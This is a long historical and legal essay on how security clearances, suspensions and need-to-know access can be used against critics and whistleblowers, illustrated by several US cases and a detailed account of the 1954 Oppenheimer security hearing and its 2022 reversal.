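# Security clearances and access controls used against dissenting insiders, from Oppenheimer to AI labs

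## How security vetting works and how it can be used against critics

A security clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. The United States has three main levels: Confidential, for information whose release could damage national security; Secret, if the damage could be serious; and Top Secret, if it could be exceptionally grave. *Revoking Clearances on a Whim Hurts Whistleblowers—and the Rest of Us*, an essay from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the number of clearance holders in the late 2010s at over four million, including soldiers, medical staff, scientists and engineers.

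Agencies have wide discretion over who keeps a clearance, and under the Egan doctrine, from a 1988 Supreme Court case, courts generally do not review the merits of their decisions. Agencies can therefore use the system to remove an inconvenient colleague as well as a spy. Since the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, a number of Americans who criticised policy or reported misconduct have claimed that the security charge against them was a pretext, meaning that the charge, whether true or false, was not the real reason for the action. Their employers have usually replied that the breach was real and that critics have to follow the rules too. The same dispute now arises at companies that build advanced AI. To keep spies away from their models, they vet and monitor staff, including those whose job is to find fault with the models.

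### From application to appeal

A person cannot apply for a clearance without a sponsoring agency. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research institute RAND, divides the process into six steps, beginning when an agency makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the person. The applicant then completes a long questionnaire about subjects including foreign contacts, drug use, arrests and money. After a first round of database checks, the agency may grant an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. An investigator verifies the answers and, where the level requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations. A separate official, the adjudicator, reads the file and decides whether the person is eligible.

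The last step, continuous vetting, continues as long as the person holds the position. Automated checks look for signs of trouble in seven categories of data, including criminal activity, credit, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. This replaces reinvestigations every five to ten years. DCSA (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for defence contractors' staff in May and now asks them to complete a questionnaire every five years. Walsh and colleagues write that the whole federal workforce is enrolled, which seems overstated. The government's quarterly progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, describes gradual enrolment, and *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job-board blog, reports that 74 percent were enrolled in the second quarter of fiscal 2026. The same post reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled.

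Vetting draws on reports from people as well as on databases. Vetted staff must report behaviour, their own or others', that might indicate risk. A manager's complaint about a troublesome employee can therefore reach the security office by the same route as a warning about a spy.

When such information arrives about someone who already holds a clearance, the agency can suspend it, which takes away clearance or access temporarily while an inquiry runs, or move to revoke it, which is a final decision. The two differ sharply in what the agency owes the person. President Clinton (1995), in *Executive Order 12968*, set out the review that follows a denial or revocation:

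- a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, which practitioners call a statement of reasons
- the documents behind the decision, on request and within 30 days, so far as disclosure law allows
- the right to a lawyer at the person's own expense, and to reply in writing
- a chance to appear in person before an authority other than the investigating entity
- a written appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

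The order lists no such steps for suspensions and sets no deadline for ending one. POGO describes the order as covering suspended clearances too, but its review section deals only with denials and revocations. Even for a revocation, an agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that providing it would damage national security by revealing classified information, and nobody can appeal the certification.

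The process also depends on the person's employer. A judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) decides contractors' cases, subject to appeal. For military members and civilian Pentagon employees, according to FEDweek, the judge only makes a recommendation and an appeals board decides. A case can take months. Jones's *DOHA Hearings* describes one software engineer whose case took 266 days from statement of reasons to denial, 43 of them during a government shutdown. DOHA publishes no average for comparison.

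In February 2026 the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had acted unlawfully by holding personal appearance hearings in cases where it was also the investigating agency. The Department of War's *Legal Determination* (2026) stopped the hearings, voided the decisions based on them and sent the cases to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. Matthews also found that DCSA had failed to meet its obligations on the right to counsel, witness testimony and giving people the evidence in time. A Justice Department opinion in May extended the bar to intelligence components that investigate their own personnel, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a trade outlet. Neither document changes the rules on suspension, and Matthews noted that the head of a Pentagon component may still suspend a person's access "at any time".

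### The standard of decision

Adjudicators in every agency apply the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The thirteen guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, personal conduct, debt, alcohol, drugs, handling of protected information and computer use. The adjudicator weighs everything known about the person, good and bad, and may find them eligible only if this is "clearly consistent" with the national interest. The adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

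A reasonable doubt about someone's future conduct is enough to deny a clearance, whereas in a disciplinary hearing the employer has to show that the employee did something wrong. The rule has a sensible basis, since clearing one spy can do far more harm than wrongly excluding one loyal person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency counts the first mistake as 99 times worse than the second. It should then exclude anyone whose chance of being a spy is above 1 percent. Among people just over that line, about 99 in 100 would be loyal. An agency that uses this standard accepts in advance that it will exclude some loyal people, and they bear the harm.

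A small lapse can create that doubt. The guidelines allow an unfavourable decision on a single criterion, even if the conduct is neither recent nor part of a pattern. Potentially disqualifying conduct includes "any failure to comply" with the rules for protecting sensitive information, storing it in an unauthorised place, and putting software on a system without permission. The personal conduct guideline adds "disruptive" behaviour and breaking a written commitment to an employer.

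The guidelines also give adjudicators ample grounds to excuse violations. An inadvertent violation may count for little if the person reported it promptly and it isn't part of a pattern. Misuse of a computer may be excusable if it was minor and done only for efficiency. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, reject the charge that the process is secretive or arbitrary, pointing to these public standards and to how few events disqualify anyone automatically. That seems a fair description of the rules, but the rules leave a great deal to the adjudicator. Two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same file about an unauthorised program on a work computer, and both could cite the guidelines correctly.

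Criticism of policy is not on the list of disqualifying conduct, so an official who wanted to punish a critic would have to find something else. The guidelines on computers and information handling cover things that many employees do at some point, and POGO argues that agencies use minor infractions to hide reprisals. One of its examples is Mike Helms, a civilian intelligence specialist who was injured by a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2004. He told a House subcommittee and the press that deployed civilians were not getting medical care. Shortly afterwards, his supervisors revoked his clearance, saying he had put improper software on a work server. Helms describes the offence as an allegedly non-genuine copy of Windows. The Defense Department's inspector general later substantiated his claim of retaliation. POGO campaigns for whistleblowers and chose its cases accordingly, so they show that the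 method exists but not how common it is.

### How a job ends without a dismissal

Access, the permission to see particular information or systems, depends on both a clearance and need-to-know, the rule that a person gets only what the job requires. A cleared engineer on one submarine programme has no right to read about another. A manager can therefore cut someone off without any finding about their trustworthiness, by deciding that the work no longer calls for access. Clinton's order makes that decision conclusive.

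| Action | What the person loses | What Executive Order 12968 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that the job no longer needs access | Access; eligibility can remain | No review |
| Suspension | Clearance or access while an inquiry runs | No review procedure specified |
| Revocation | Eligibility itself | Explanation, reply, personal appearance and appeal, with exceptions |

None of these is formally a dismissal, and the order treats eligibility separately from hiring and retention. But many jobs consist entirely of classified work, or take place in buildings that only cleared people may enter. *Security Clearance Conundrum* (Gilchrist 2017), a law review article, describes the case of Wagih Makky, an aviation security expert at the Transportation Security Administration. The agency put him on paid leave in March 2003 and suspended his clearance in January 2005. When he sued, the appeals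 court held that from the date of the suspension he was not qualified "on the most basic level" for his position. He also could not see the classified material behind the suspension, because he no longer had a clearance.

Gilchrist also cites the case of Gargiulo, a Homeland Security employee. The department suspended his clearance and then suspended him from his job indefinitely. A federal appeals court ruled that he had no constitutional right to receive the documents behind the clearance decision before the job suspension took effect. Gilchrist wants courts to review clearance decisions and chose cases that support that argument, but the two rulings are clear enough. Losing a clearance also hurts a specialist's chances with other employers, since jobs in the field usually require one. According to POGO, the usual outcome is a change of career or a large pay cut.

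### The private employer's version

A private company can do most of this without security clearances. Before hiring, it may check criminal records, past employers and qualifications. If an outside firm compiles the report, US law requires the applicant's consent, and the employer must give notice before rejecting someone because of it. After hiring, the company applies the need-to-know principle by sorting its systems into tiers and giving each role only the access it needs, so only a few people can see source code or unreleased designs. Software logs downloads, uploads and messages, and an insider-risk team, which looks for theft, leaks and sabotage, investigates anything unusual. Many technology firms, including AI developers, work this way.

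The final step, dismissal, is simpler at a private company than in government. In every state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so a company may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, or without stating a reason. Unless a contract or company policy provides otherwise, the employee gets no published guidelines, no statement of reasons and no appeal. But if a statute protects what the employee disclosed, a court can review the company's reasons for the dismissal, including whether the alleged breach mattered. A clearance holder generally cannot get that review.

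A breach in a private job can also affect a later clearance application, because the federal guidelines count the unauthorised release of a company's proprietary information as a possible security concern.

### Critics, reporters and leakers

Dissent here means openly disagreeing with an organisation's policy or reporting that it has done wrong. A security office may respond to three kinds of insider in the same way, although their legal positions differ considerably.

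A policy critic argues in memos, meetings or public that the organisation is making a mistake. John Brennan, a former CIA director, was such a critic when the White House announced in August 2018 that President Trump intended to revoke his clearance. The press secretary, Sarah Sanders, cited "unfounded and outrageous allegations" that Brennan had made about the administration. POGO called the announcement a weaponisation of clearances and said it was unclear whether Brennan had actually lost his clearance.

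Someone who reports wrongdoing through a permitted channel has a stronger claim, because the report may be a protected disclosure, which a law or rule forbids the employer to punish. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, guidance on a federal inspectors general website, gives two conditions. The employee must reasonably believe that wrongdoing has occurred, and must tell someone authorized to receive the report. For staff of contractors and grantees, wrongdoing includes gross waste, abuse of authority, a violation of law and a substantial danger to public health or safety. Permitted recipients include inspectors general, members of Congress and managers responsible for investigating misconduct. Ordinary disagreement with a policy does not meet the first condition.

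A leaker gives protected information to someone with no authority to receive it, often a journalist. The federal rules on retaliatory clearance decisions do not protect disclosures to the press, regardless of the leaker's motive or how serious the wrongdoing is.

These categories are easier to separate in a legal text than in an investigation. People in all three may collect documents, talk to outsiders and fall out with their managers, and a monitoring system records much the same activity for each. People can also disagree about which category someone belongs in. Lt. Col. Jason Amerine, an Army officer, told members of Congress about infighting between agencies over hostage recovery. The Army claimed that he had improperly disclosed classified information and took his clearance, while POGO considers what he told Congress protected. The Defense Department's inspector general did not substantiate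 his retaliation claim. The Army eventually dropped its investigation and awarded him the Legion of Merit.

### Four questions for each case

Motive is rarely on record, so any judgement about a case has to rest on circumstances that outsiders can check. Four of them are worth asking about every time:

1. Was the alleged breach real, and had the organisation tolerated it before?
2. Did it treat others who did the same thing in the same way?
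3. Did the inquiry begin after the dissent?
4. Who decided, and could anyone independent review the decision?

An invented example shows how the answers can conflict. Ruth Adler, a cleared engineer at a naval laboratory, tells the inspector general in March that her group has falsified pump tests. In May the laboratory's security office opens an inquiry into her. It finds that two years earlier she emailed a restricted spreadsheet to her home address to finish a report. In June her director suspends her access, and she spends eleven months at home before she receives a statement of reasons.

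Adler did send the email, and the rule against it is serious. But the breach may still be a pretext, because the director may have acted for another reason. It matters more that nine of her twelve colleagues had done the same and that their supervisor knew. If the laboratory left the other nine alone, it will struggle to pass the same-decision test, which is whether the employer would have done the same had the person said nothing. If it suspended all ten, her claim looks weak. Adler will have trouble finding out which happened because the laboratory holds the records.

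The dates favour Adler, though less than they might seem to. An inquiry that opens two months after a complaint looks like a response to it, but a complaint can also lead investigators to unrelated breaches. Some employees complain because they already expect discipline and hope for protection. Her case would be weaker if the laboratory could produce a security file on her from before March, and stronger if the inquiry had started with a request from the manager whose tests she had questioned.

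If her director had approved the pump tests, he would have suspended a witness against himself, and Clinton's order would not have required him to explain the decision to anyone outside the laboratory during the eleven months before the statement of reasons.

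## The Oppenheimer security hearing of 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and by the end of the Second World War he was one of the best-known physicists in the United States. From 1947 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine outside experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme. In June 1954 the commission denied him access to classified information, although nobody had shown that he had ever leaked any. He had lied to security officers in 1943 and had later given advice that powerful people disliked.

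### The advice of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Atomic Energy Commission began reviewing its whole programme. The hardest question was whether to start a crash effort on the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy hydrogen. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, the commissioners described a weapon that would obliterate 100 square miles or more, and conceded that they could not settle the matter among themselves.

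The Atomic Energy Commission had first consulted its General Advisory Committee. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949, while Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. They wrote that once engineers had solved the ignition problem, only the means of delivery would limit the bomb's power, because adding cheap deuterium would make it larger (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight thought it wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment.

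They disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb, which they feared might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet reply to a proposal that both countries renounce the bomb. They condemned the weapon just as strongly, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light".

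The same report called for more nuclear weapons of other kinds. The committee thought the country produced too little bomb material, so it urged high-priority studies of new plants and told the commission not to reject projects because of their cost. It also recommended more work on tactical atomic weapons.

In January 1950, President Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme to go ahead. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay in Partisan Review, Oppenheimer offered a few months later to resign as chairman because he had disapproved of the programme the committee now had to advise on. He stayed until 1952 and then became a consultant to the commission.

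### From Borden's letter to the charges

William Borden had been the senior staff member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The National Park Service's *People of the AEC William Borden* says he influenced the committee's chairman in favour of the Super, and that his ideal weapon was a nuclear-powered aeroplane carrying hydrogen bombs. He lost that job in the spring of 1953, partly because of an incident with secret documents, and went to work for Westinghouse.

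On 7 November 1953, William Borden wrote to J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, that in his opinion Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*). Borden listed Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, his payments to the party until 1942 and his false statements to investigators. He also listed Oppenheimer's policy advice, and concluded that Oppenheimer had probably given it under Soviet direction.

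Borden wrongly claimed that Oppenheimer had opposed every postwar effort to produce more bomb material or obtain more uranium. Oppenheimer had signed the 1949 report, which asked for studies of both. Borden also offered little that was new, since he relied heavily on FBI data that the commission had received by May 1953. He wrote that he was acting on his own initiative. *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*, the historian Gregg Herken's source notes for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, records Borden's claim that he consulted nobody at the AEC, but Herken adds that its chairman, Lewis Strauss, already knew Borden's case against Oppenheimer.

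Hoover passed the letter to the White House. On 3 December President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and government secrets until the matter was settled. Senator Joseph McCarthy was then hunting for Communists in government, and the administration had reason to fear that he would take up the case. Strauss had to carry out the order. As a commissioner in 1949, he had argued for the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer had ridiculed his position on isotope exports at a congressional hearing that year. On 21 December Strauss and the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges and let him know that he could resign instead, but he refused.

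The letter of charges, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953), followed two days later. In it, Nichols suspended the clearance "effective immediately" and wrote that the allegations would raise questions about Oppenheimer's truthfulness, conduct and even loyalty "until disproved". Oppenheimer had 30 days to answer and ask for a hearing. If he did not, Nichols would decide the case on the existing file.

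Nichols did not number the charges, but historians usually count 24. All but the last, which concerns the hydrogen bomb, are about Oppenheimer's associations and how he handled a wartime Soviet approach. The associations included his former fiancée Jean Tatlock, his wife's first husband, his subscription to a Communist newspaper and his membership of a council of the Consumers Union, a product-testing group that a House committee had labelled a Communist front.

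In the final paragraph of the charges, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, and had continued to oppose it after the president's decision. He also alleged that Oppenheimer had sent the committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, had persuaded other scientists not to join it, and had slowed it down. The charges thus included criticism of policy, which today's guidelines do not list as disqualifying.

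Oppenheimer answered in March with an account of his life. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), he told Nichols that he did not want to keep an advisory post if nobody needed his advice, but that he could not accept the suggestion that he was unfit for public service.

### How the hearing worked

The hearing ran behind closed doors from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The board's three members were Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina; Thomas Morgan, a New York industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. The hearing was formally an inquiry with no prosecution, but Roger Robb, a trial lawyer whom the commission hired as counsel to the board, cross-examined Oppenheimer and his witnesses as a prosecutor would. Robb called eight witnesses, and Lloyd Garrison, who led Oppenheimer's four lawyers, called 32.

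Unlike Robb, Garrison had neither a clearance nor the government's files. He had at first chosen not to apply for a clearance, and when he did apply, it did not arrive in time. The board spent the week before the hearing reading the FBI's material on Oppenheimer with Robb's help, and Gray turned down Garrison's request to attend. Oppenheimer could not see the classified evidence either. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Oppenheimer* (2022) that the suspension had removed the clearance he needed to read it.

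Robb used the files to surprise Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer testified that the General Advisory Committee had been "surprisingly unanimous" in 1949 and that he had not known what the absent Seaborg thought. Robb then produced a letter that Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer two weeks before the meeting. In it, Seaborg deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but wrote that he could not conclude the country should hold back. The letter came from Oppenheimer's own committee files, which the commission now held. An honest witness might well have forgotten it after four and a half years, but a dishonest one could have claimed to, so the board had to judge from how Oppenheimer reacted. Garrison could not prepare him for such documents because Robb did not have to disclose them.

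The FBI also listened to the defence. Herken's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb cite bureau files on wiretaps that Hoover approved and on an informant at Oppenheimer's institute in Princeton. A History News Network review of Priscilla McMillan's book about the case reports her finding that agents bugged Oppenheimer's privileged talks with his attorney and gave the information to the prosecuting side. In a criminal trial, this could have ended the case. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not object at the hearing because they did not know about the bugging.

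The commission's majority later defended the procedure, pointing out that Oppenheimer had been present to confront every witness, that his lawyers could cross-examine all of them, and that counsel had argued orally and in writing (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). This was true, but these protections covered only the evidence that the defence could see.

The testimony mostly favoured Oppenheimer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), only one witness, Borden, directly accused him of disloyalty. In a summary the federation cites, 30 witnesses testified that he was not a security risk, five testified that he was, and three were not asked directly. The federation supported Oppenheimer and most of the witnesses were his own, so the tally is better evidence of his standing among colleagues than of the merits of the case. The board did not support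 Borden's accusation. Time's *National Affairs* reported Gray's statement that the board had no evidence before it that Oppenheimer had acted as an espionage agent.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, was one of two witnesses who did Oppenheimer more harm. He testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but had found his actions confused and complicated, and that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. Asked about Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgement since 1945, Teller said it would be wiser not to grant clearance. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, replied in his brief that Teller was objecting to Oppenheimer's opinions.

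General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, testified that under his reading of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act he would not clear Oppenheimer in 1954. He thought the Act forbade clearing anyone who might be a danger, even if the chance was only 5 or 10 percent and however useful the person was. But Groves had chosen Oppenheimer for the project, said he would have made the same choice again, and would have been amazed by any deliberately disloyal act.

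### The verdicts and their changing grounds

The board reported on 27 May. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. Gray and Morgan nevertheless voted against restoring his clearance, for four reasons:

- his continuing conduct and associations showed serious disregard for the security system
- he was susceptible to influence
- his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme was disturbing enough to raise doubt about his future participation in defence work
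- he had been less than candid in parts of his testimony.

The third reason came close to making enthusiasm for a policy a condition of clearance, which would leave advisers little freedom to argue against it. In passages that Time's *The Atom* quoted, the two men found that the project would have gone ahead "with considerably more vigor" had Oppenheimer supported it enthusiastically. They held that his opposition had affected the country's security "whatever the motivation".

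The evidence for the finding about influence was also weak. It consisted of three episodes involving the physicist Edward Condon, who had urged Oppenheimer to help colleagues in trouble. In the first, Oppenheimer protested in 1943 when the Army drafted Rossi Lomanitz, a young physicist with Communist ties. Garrison noted in his brief that Lomanitz's laboratory director, Ernest Lawrence, had objected even more vehemently.

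Evans dissented, arguing that the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on substantially the same information and that a free country should not deny a man clearance for something it had already excused.

Nichols sent the commission his recommendation on 12 June, on different grounds from the board's. He relied mainly on Oppenheimer's lies in 1943. He found no sinister motive in Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb and used that evidence only to test whether Oppenheimer told the truth. This was a stronger case than the board's, and Garrison did not see it before the commissioners voted. They had already refused to hear Garrison argue in person. Oppenheimer had also waived his right to a review by the Personnel Security Review Board because he wanted an immediate decision.

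On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had voted 4 to 1 against him. Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion. Thomas Murray agreed with the result but wrote separately that the others had missed the main issue and that Oppenheimer was "disloyal". Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, dissented.

The majority based their decision on "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations with Communists, which they said went beyond what prudence allowed. They gave six examples of the character defects, and Smyth (1954) answered each one in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

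| Episode | The majority | Smyth |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet approach through Haakon Chevalier, 1943 | Oppenheimer admitted telling an Army security officer a tissue of lies | Inexcusable, but 11 years old and never repeated |
| His letter supporting Lomanitz, 1943 | He testified that he would not have written it had he known facts that, on the record, he did know | An understandable error of memory about a carefully qualified letter |
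| Rudy Lambert, a Communist Party official | He indicated in 1943 that he did not know Lambert, then testified that he had met him at least six times | The charge depends on a garbled transcript |
| His newspaper letter about the physicist Bernard Peters, 1949 | It contradicted what he had told a congressional committee | It defended a scientist's right to a teaching job and did not withdraw the testimony |
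| Seaborg's letter, 1949 | He left Seaborg's view out of the committee's report | He had nothing to gain by hiding a letter and then leaving it in the files |
| Joseph Weinberg, a former student | He told the FBI in 1950 that he had not known Weinberg was a Communist, though he had said so to an officer in 1943 | The charge depends on the same garbled transcript |

Smyth was persuasive on the last five, which are the kind of contradiction most people would fall into over eleven years of questioning. He did not try to excuse Oppenheimer on the first, and he based his dissent on a different view of what clearance is for. The security system, he wrote, was "nothing to worship". In his opinion the only question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets, and character mattered only so far as it bore on that. Investigators had followed Oppenheimer's movements and checked his mail and telephone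 calls for much of eleven years, and the record held no sign that he had ever revealed a secret.

The majority also wrote that neither they nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This is hard to accept as a description of the board's reasoning, since Gray and Morgan had made his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme one of their four reasons. Smyth called the hydrogen bomb charges the most important in Nichols's letter and found that the evidence did not support them at all. According to an estimate in the Partisan Review essay, the dispute over the bomb filled about two-thirds of the transcript.

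### The strength of the case against him

The Chevalier episode would trouble a security officer in any period. In the winter of 1942–43, in Oppenheimer's kitchen, his close friend Haakon Chevalier told him that George Eltenton, a chemical engineer, had a way of passing technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he told security officers nothing for about eight months. In August 1943 he volunteered an account to Colonel Boris Pash of Army counter-intelligence, but he invented a story of three approaches instead of one and would not name the intermediary. He named Chevalier in December, when Groves ordered him to.

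For about four months, the officers guarding the bomb project had a false account of a Soviet espionage attempt from the director of its main laboratory. Oppenheimer admitted under oath that his refusal had impeded the investigation. Asked why he had lied, he said he had been an idiot. Wellerstein thinks he was more likely protecting his brother Frank, and Herken's notes for chapter 17 cite FBI papers on a story, told to the bureau in December 1943, that Frank had been involved. The majority added that one of Oppenheimer's two accounts must be false, so he was guilty of either lying to a federal officer in 1943 or perjury in 1954. But he had told the FBI in 1946 what he told the board, and had admitted then that he made up the earlier story, which weakens the majority's argument.

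Oppenheimer also had real Communist associations. He acknowledged giving cash regularly through the Communist Party from 1937 to at least 1942, and described himself as a former fellow traveller. His brother, his sister-in-law, his wife and Tatlock had all belonged to the party. He spent a night with Tatlock while running Los Alamos, and told the board that he did not consider this bad security. He was still in touch with Chevalier, who stayed at his house in 1950 and saw him twice in Paris in December 1953, the month his clearance was suspended.

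The historian Alex Wellerstein considers the hearing a sham because of the motives behind it, but he still finds it very hard to say that Oppenheimer met the standard for a nuclear clearance in 1954. He doubts that a weapons laboratory director with as many friends and relatives in a radical movement would be cleared today. Oppenheimer's defenders argued that he had proved himself through his service. Wellerstein replies that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, also did excellent work there.

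### What revocation added

Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired on 30 June 1954, the day after the commission's decision, and his clearance would have ended with it. If the aim was to keep him away from secrets, the commissioners could have stopped asking for his advice, which Nichols had judged they could do without. Rabi made this point at the hearing when he said, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

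There were arguments for making a formal decision rather than letting Oppenheimer's contract lapse. He advised other parts of the government, and had served on more than 35 committees and panels by Borden's count. A lapsed contract would have left the accusation unresolved, and another agency or a later commission could have cleared him again. The commission was also under political pressure. W. Sterling Cole, the chairman of the Joint Committee, let it be known in June that he might hold hearings if it cleared Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer himself had turned down an offer from Strauss and Nichols to let him leave quietly.

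These arguments explain why the commission held a hearing once the president had acted, but they did not require it to publish a finding that Oppenheimer had fundamental defects of character. That finding was the main thing the revocation added. It ended his influence in Washington, both inside and outside classified work, which letting his contract lapse would not have done. Before deciding the case, the commission released the 992-page transcript, although the board had assured witnesses that the commission would not initiate any release. The transcript, which anyone could now buy, recorded his affair, his family's politics and his admission that he had lied. McMillan concluded that the revocation was purely punitive and that Strauss had orchestrated it.

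### The four questions

The breach was real, and officials had tolerated it for a decade. Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared in July 1943 over the objections of Army security officers, calling him "absolutely essential", according to The New York Review of Books. The commissioners reviewed his file in 1947 and kept him on. David Lilienthal, then their chairman, testified that only the Chevalier episode in the file had gravely concerned him, and that Groves's decision to keep Oppenheimer had settled his doubts. The next chairman, Gordon Dean, reviewed the file again in 1950.

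The most telling of these reviews was the last, by Walter Whitman, who chaired the Defense Department's Research and Development Board until 1953. He read the file that year and recommended reappointing Oppenheimer as a consultant. He testified that, as far as he could recall, it already contained everything in Nichols's letter except the hydrogen bomb item. Some details came out only at the hearing, and the majority emphasized them, but Nichols had no new conduct to consider when he suspended the clearance in December. Oppenheimer's new visits to Chevalier that month do not appear in Nichols's letter.

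Oppenheimer was treated more harshly than the seven other advisers who signed the 1949 recommendation against developing the hydrogen bomb. The commission brought no charges against them for it, and Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the committee. This counts against a general purge of the bomb's opponents, though none of the seven had Oppenheimer's influence or his file. Compared with physicists who had similar left-wing pasts, however, he had long been lucky. His brother Frank and his former student David Bohm had lost their university posts some years earlier, though neither had run anything as important as Los Alamos. Both comparisons fit the view that officials overlooked Oppenheimer's file while he was useful and used it against him once he became a nuisance.

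The FBI opened its file on Oppenheimer in March 1941, according to Famous Trials' *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, more than eight years before his dissenting advice about the Super. The decision to act on the file came four years after that advice, too long a gap for the dates alone to prove much. Borden and Nichols connect the advice to the decision. Borden, an advocate of the hydrogen bomb, treated Oppenheimer's policy views as evidence of espionage, and Nichols turned the same views into a charge.

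No one independent made the decision. Strauss was a party to the policy dispute, helped choose Gray and Robb, received reports based on the FBI's surveillance, and then voted. The board came closest to being an outside body, but it had read one side's file before the defence presented its case. Oppenheimer waived one further review, whose findings would only have been advisory, and did not go to court.

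The evidence seems to favour Oppenheimer on the same-decision test. Officials who knew his past had repeatedly cleared him, and it is difficult to find a reason for the change in 1953 other than the hydrogen bomb quarrel. The main counterargument is that the security climate had also changed. Executive Order 10450, which Eisenhower signed in April 1953, required agencies to suspend anyone whose employment might not be clearly consistent with national security. Groves's testimony shows that a man with no grudge against Oppenheimer could read the law strictly enough to exclude him. Even so, it took Borden to send Nichols back to the file.

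### The effect on other scientists

Scientists protested immediately. At Los Alamos, where nearly everyone depended on a clearance, 282 people signed a petition in one day, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the total reached 492, more than half the scientific staff. At Argonne, another AEC laboratory, 214 scientists wrote to the commission. The council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared a later challenge to his loyalty might be tempted to give advice that was "politically safe" rather than technically sound.

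That warning describes a chilling effect, in which people who were not punished stay silent because they saw others punished. It was a prediction made within weeks of the board's report, and the petitions are evidence against it, since nearly five hundred employees of a weapons laboratory had just criticised their employer under their own names. However, they were defending a famous colleague, which carries less risk than opposing a weapon, and signing as a group gave them some protection.

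The formal advisory system kept working. The General Advisory Committee (1954) met from 27 to 29 May, the same days that the board's report reached Nichols and Oppenheimer, and only one member, who was abroad, was absent. It met again in July, two weeks after the revocation, again with only one member absent. Attendance lists do not show whether members had become more careful about what they told the commission. Testifying against Oppenheimer also had consequences for Teller, who lost many of his friends among physicists.

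Longer-term effects are harder to establish. Wellerstein recounts that his colleague Ed Friedman, as an undergraduate at MIT in 1954, tried to organise a protest and that his professors advised him to keep his head down to avoid political trouble. That is a direct example of fear, but one man's recollection, reported nearly seventy years later. To show that scientific advisers became more timid, a historian would need cases in which they withheld a view and later admitted that the Oppenheimer verdict was the reason. It seems likely that there were some, but the petitions and committee minutes, which are the best contemporary evidence, do not contain them.

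### The 2022 order

On 16 December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the commission's work, vacated the 1954 decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Robert Oppenheimer was wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* reported that her order found the commission had used a "flawed process" that violated its own regulations. The order cited a commission lawyer who concluded, after an internal review years after the decision, that the system had failed and done a substantial injustice to a loyal American. Granholm noted that the commission had not accused Oppenheimer of revealing or mishandling classified information. She also wrote that it had not questioned his loyalty. The majority opinion did not, but Nichols did in his letter, and so did Murray.

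The order did not grant Oppenheimer a clearance and had no practical effect, since he had died in 1967. Smithsonian magazine's *U.S. Reverses 1954 Removal of J. Robert Oppenheimer's Security Clearance* quotes Kai Bird, an Oppenheimer biographer, who welcomed the order and called the 1954 case a travesty. Senator Patrick Leahy claimed that it reaffirmed the freedom of government scientists to raise safety concerns and have their cases reviewed fairly. The order changed no rule on clearances, so Leahy was expressing a hope about how officials would behave.

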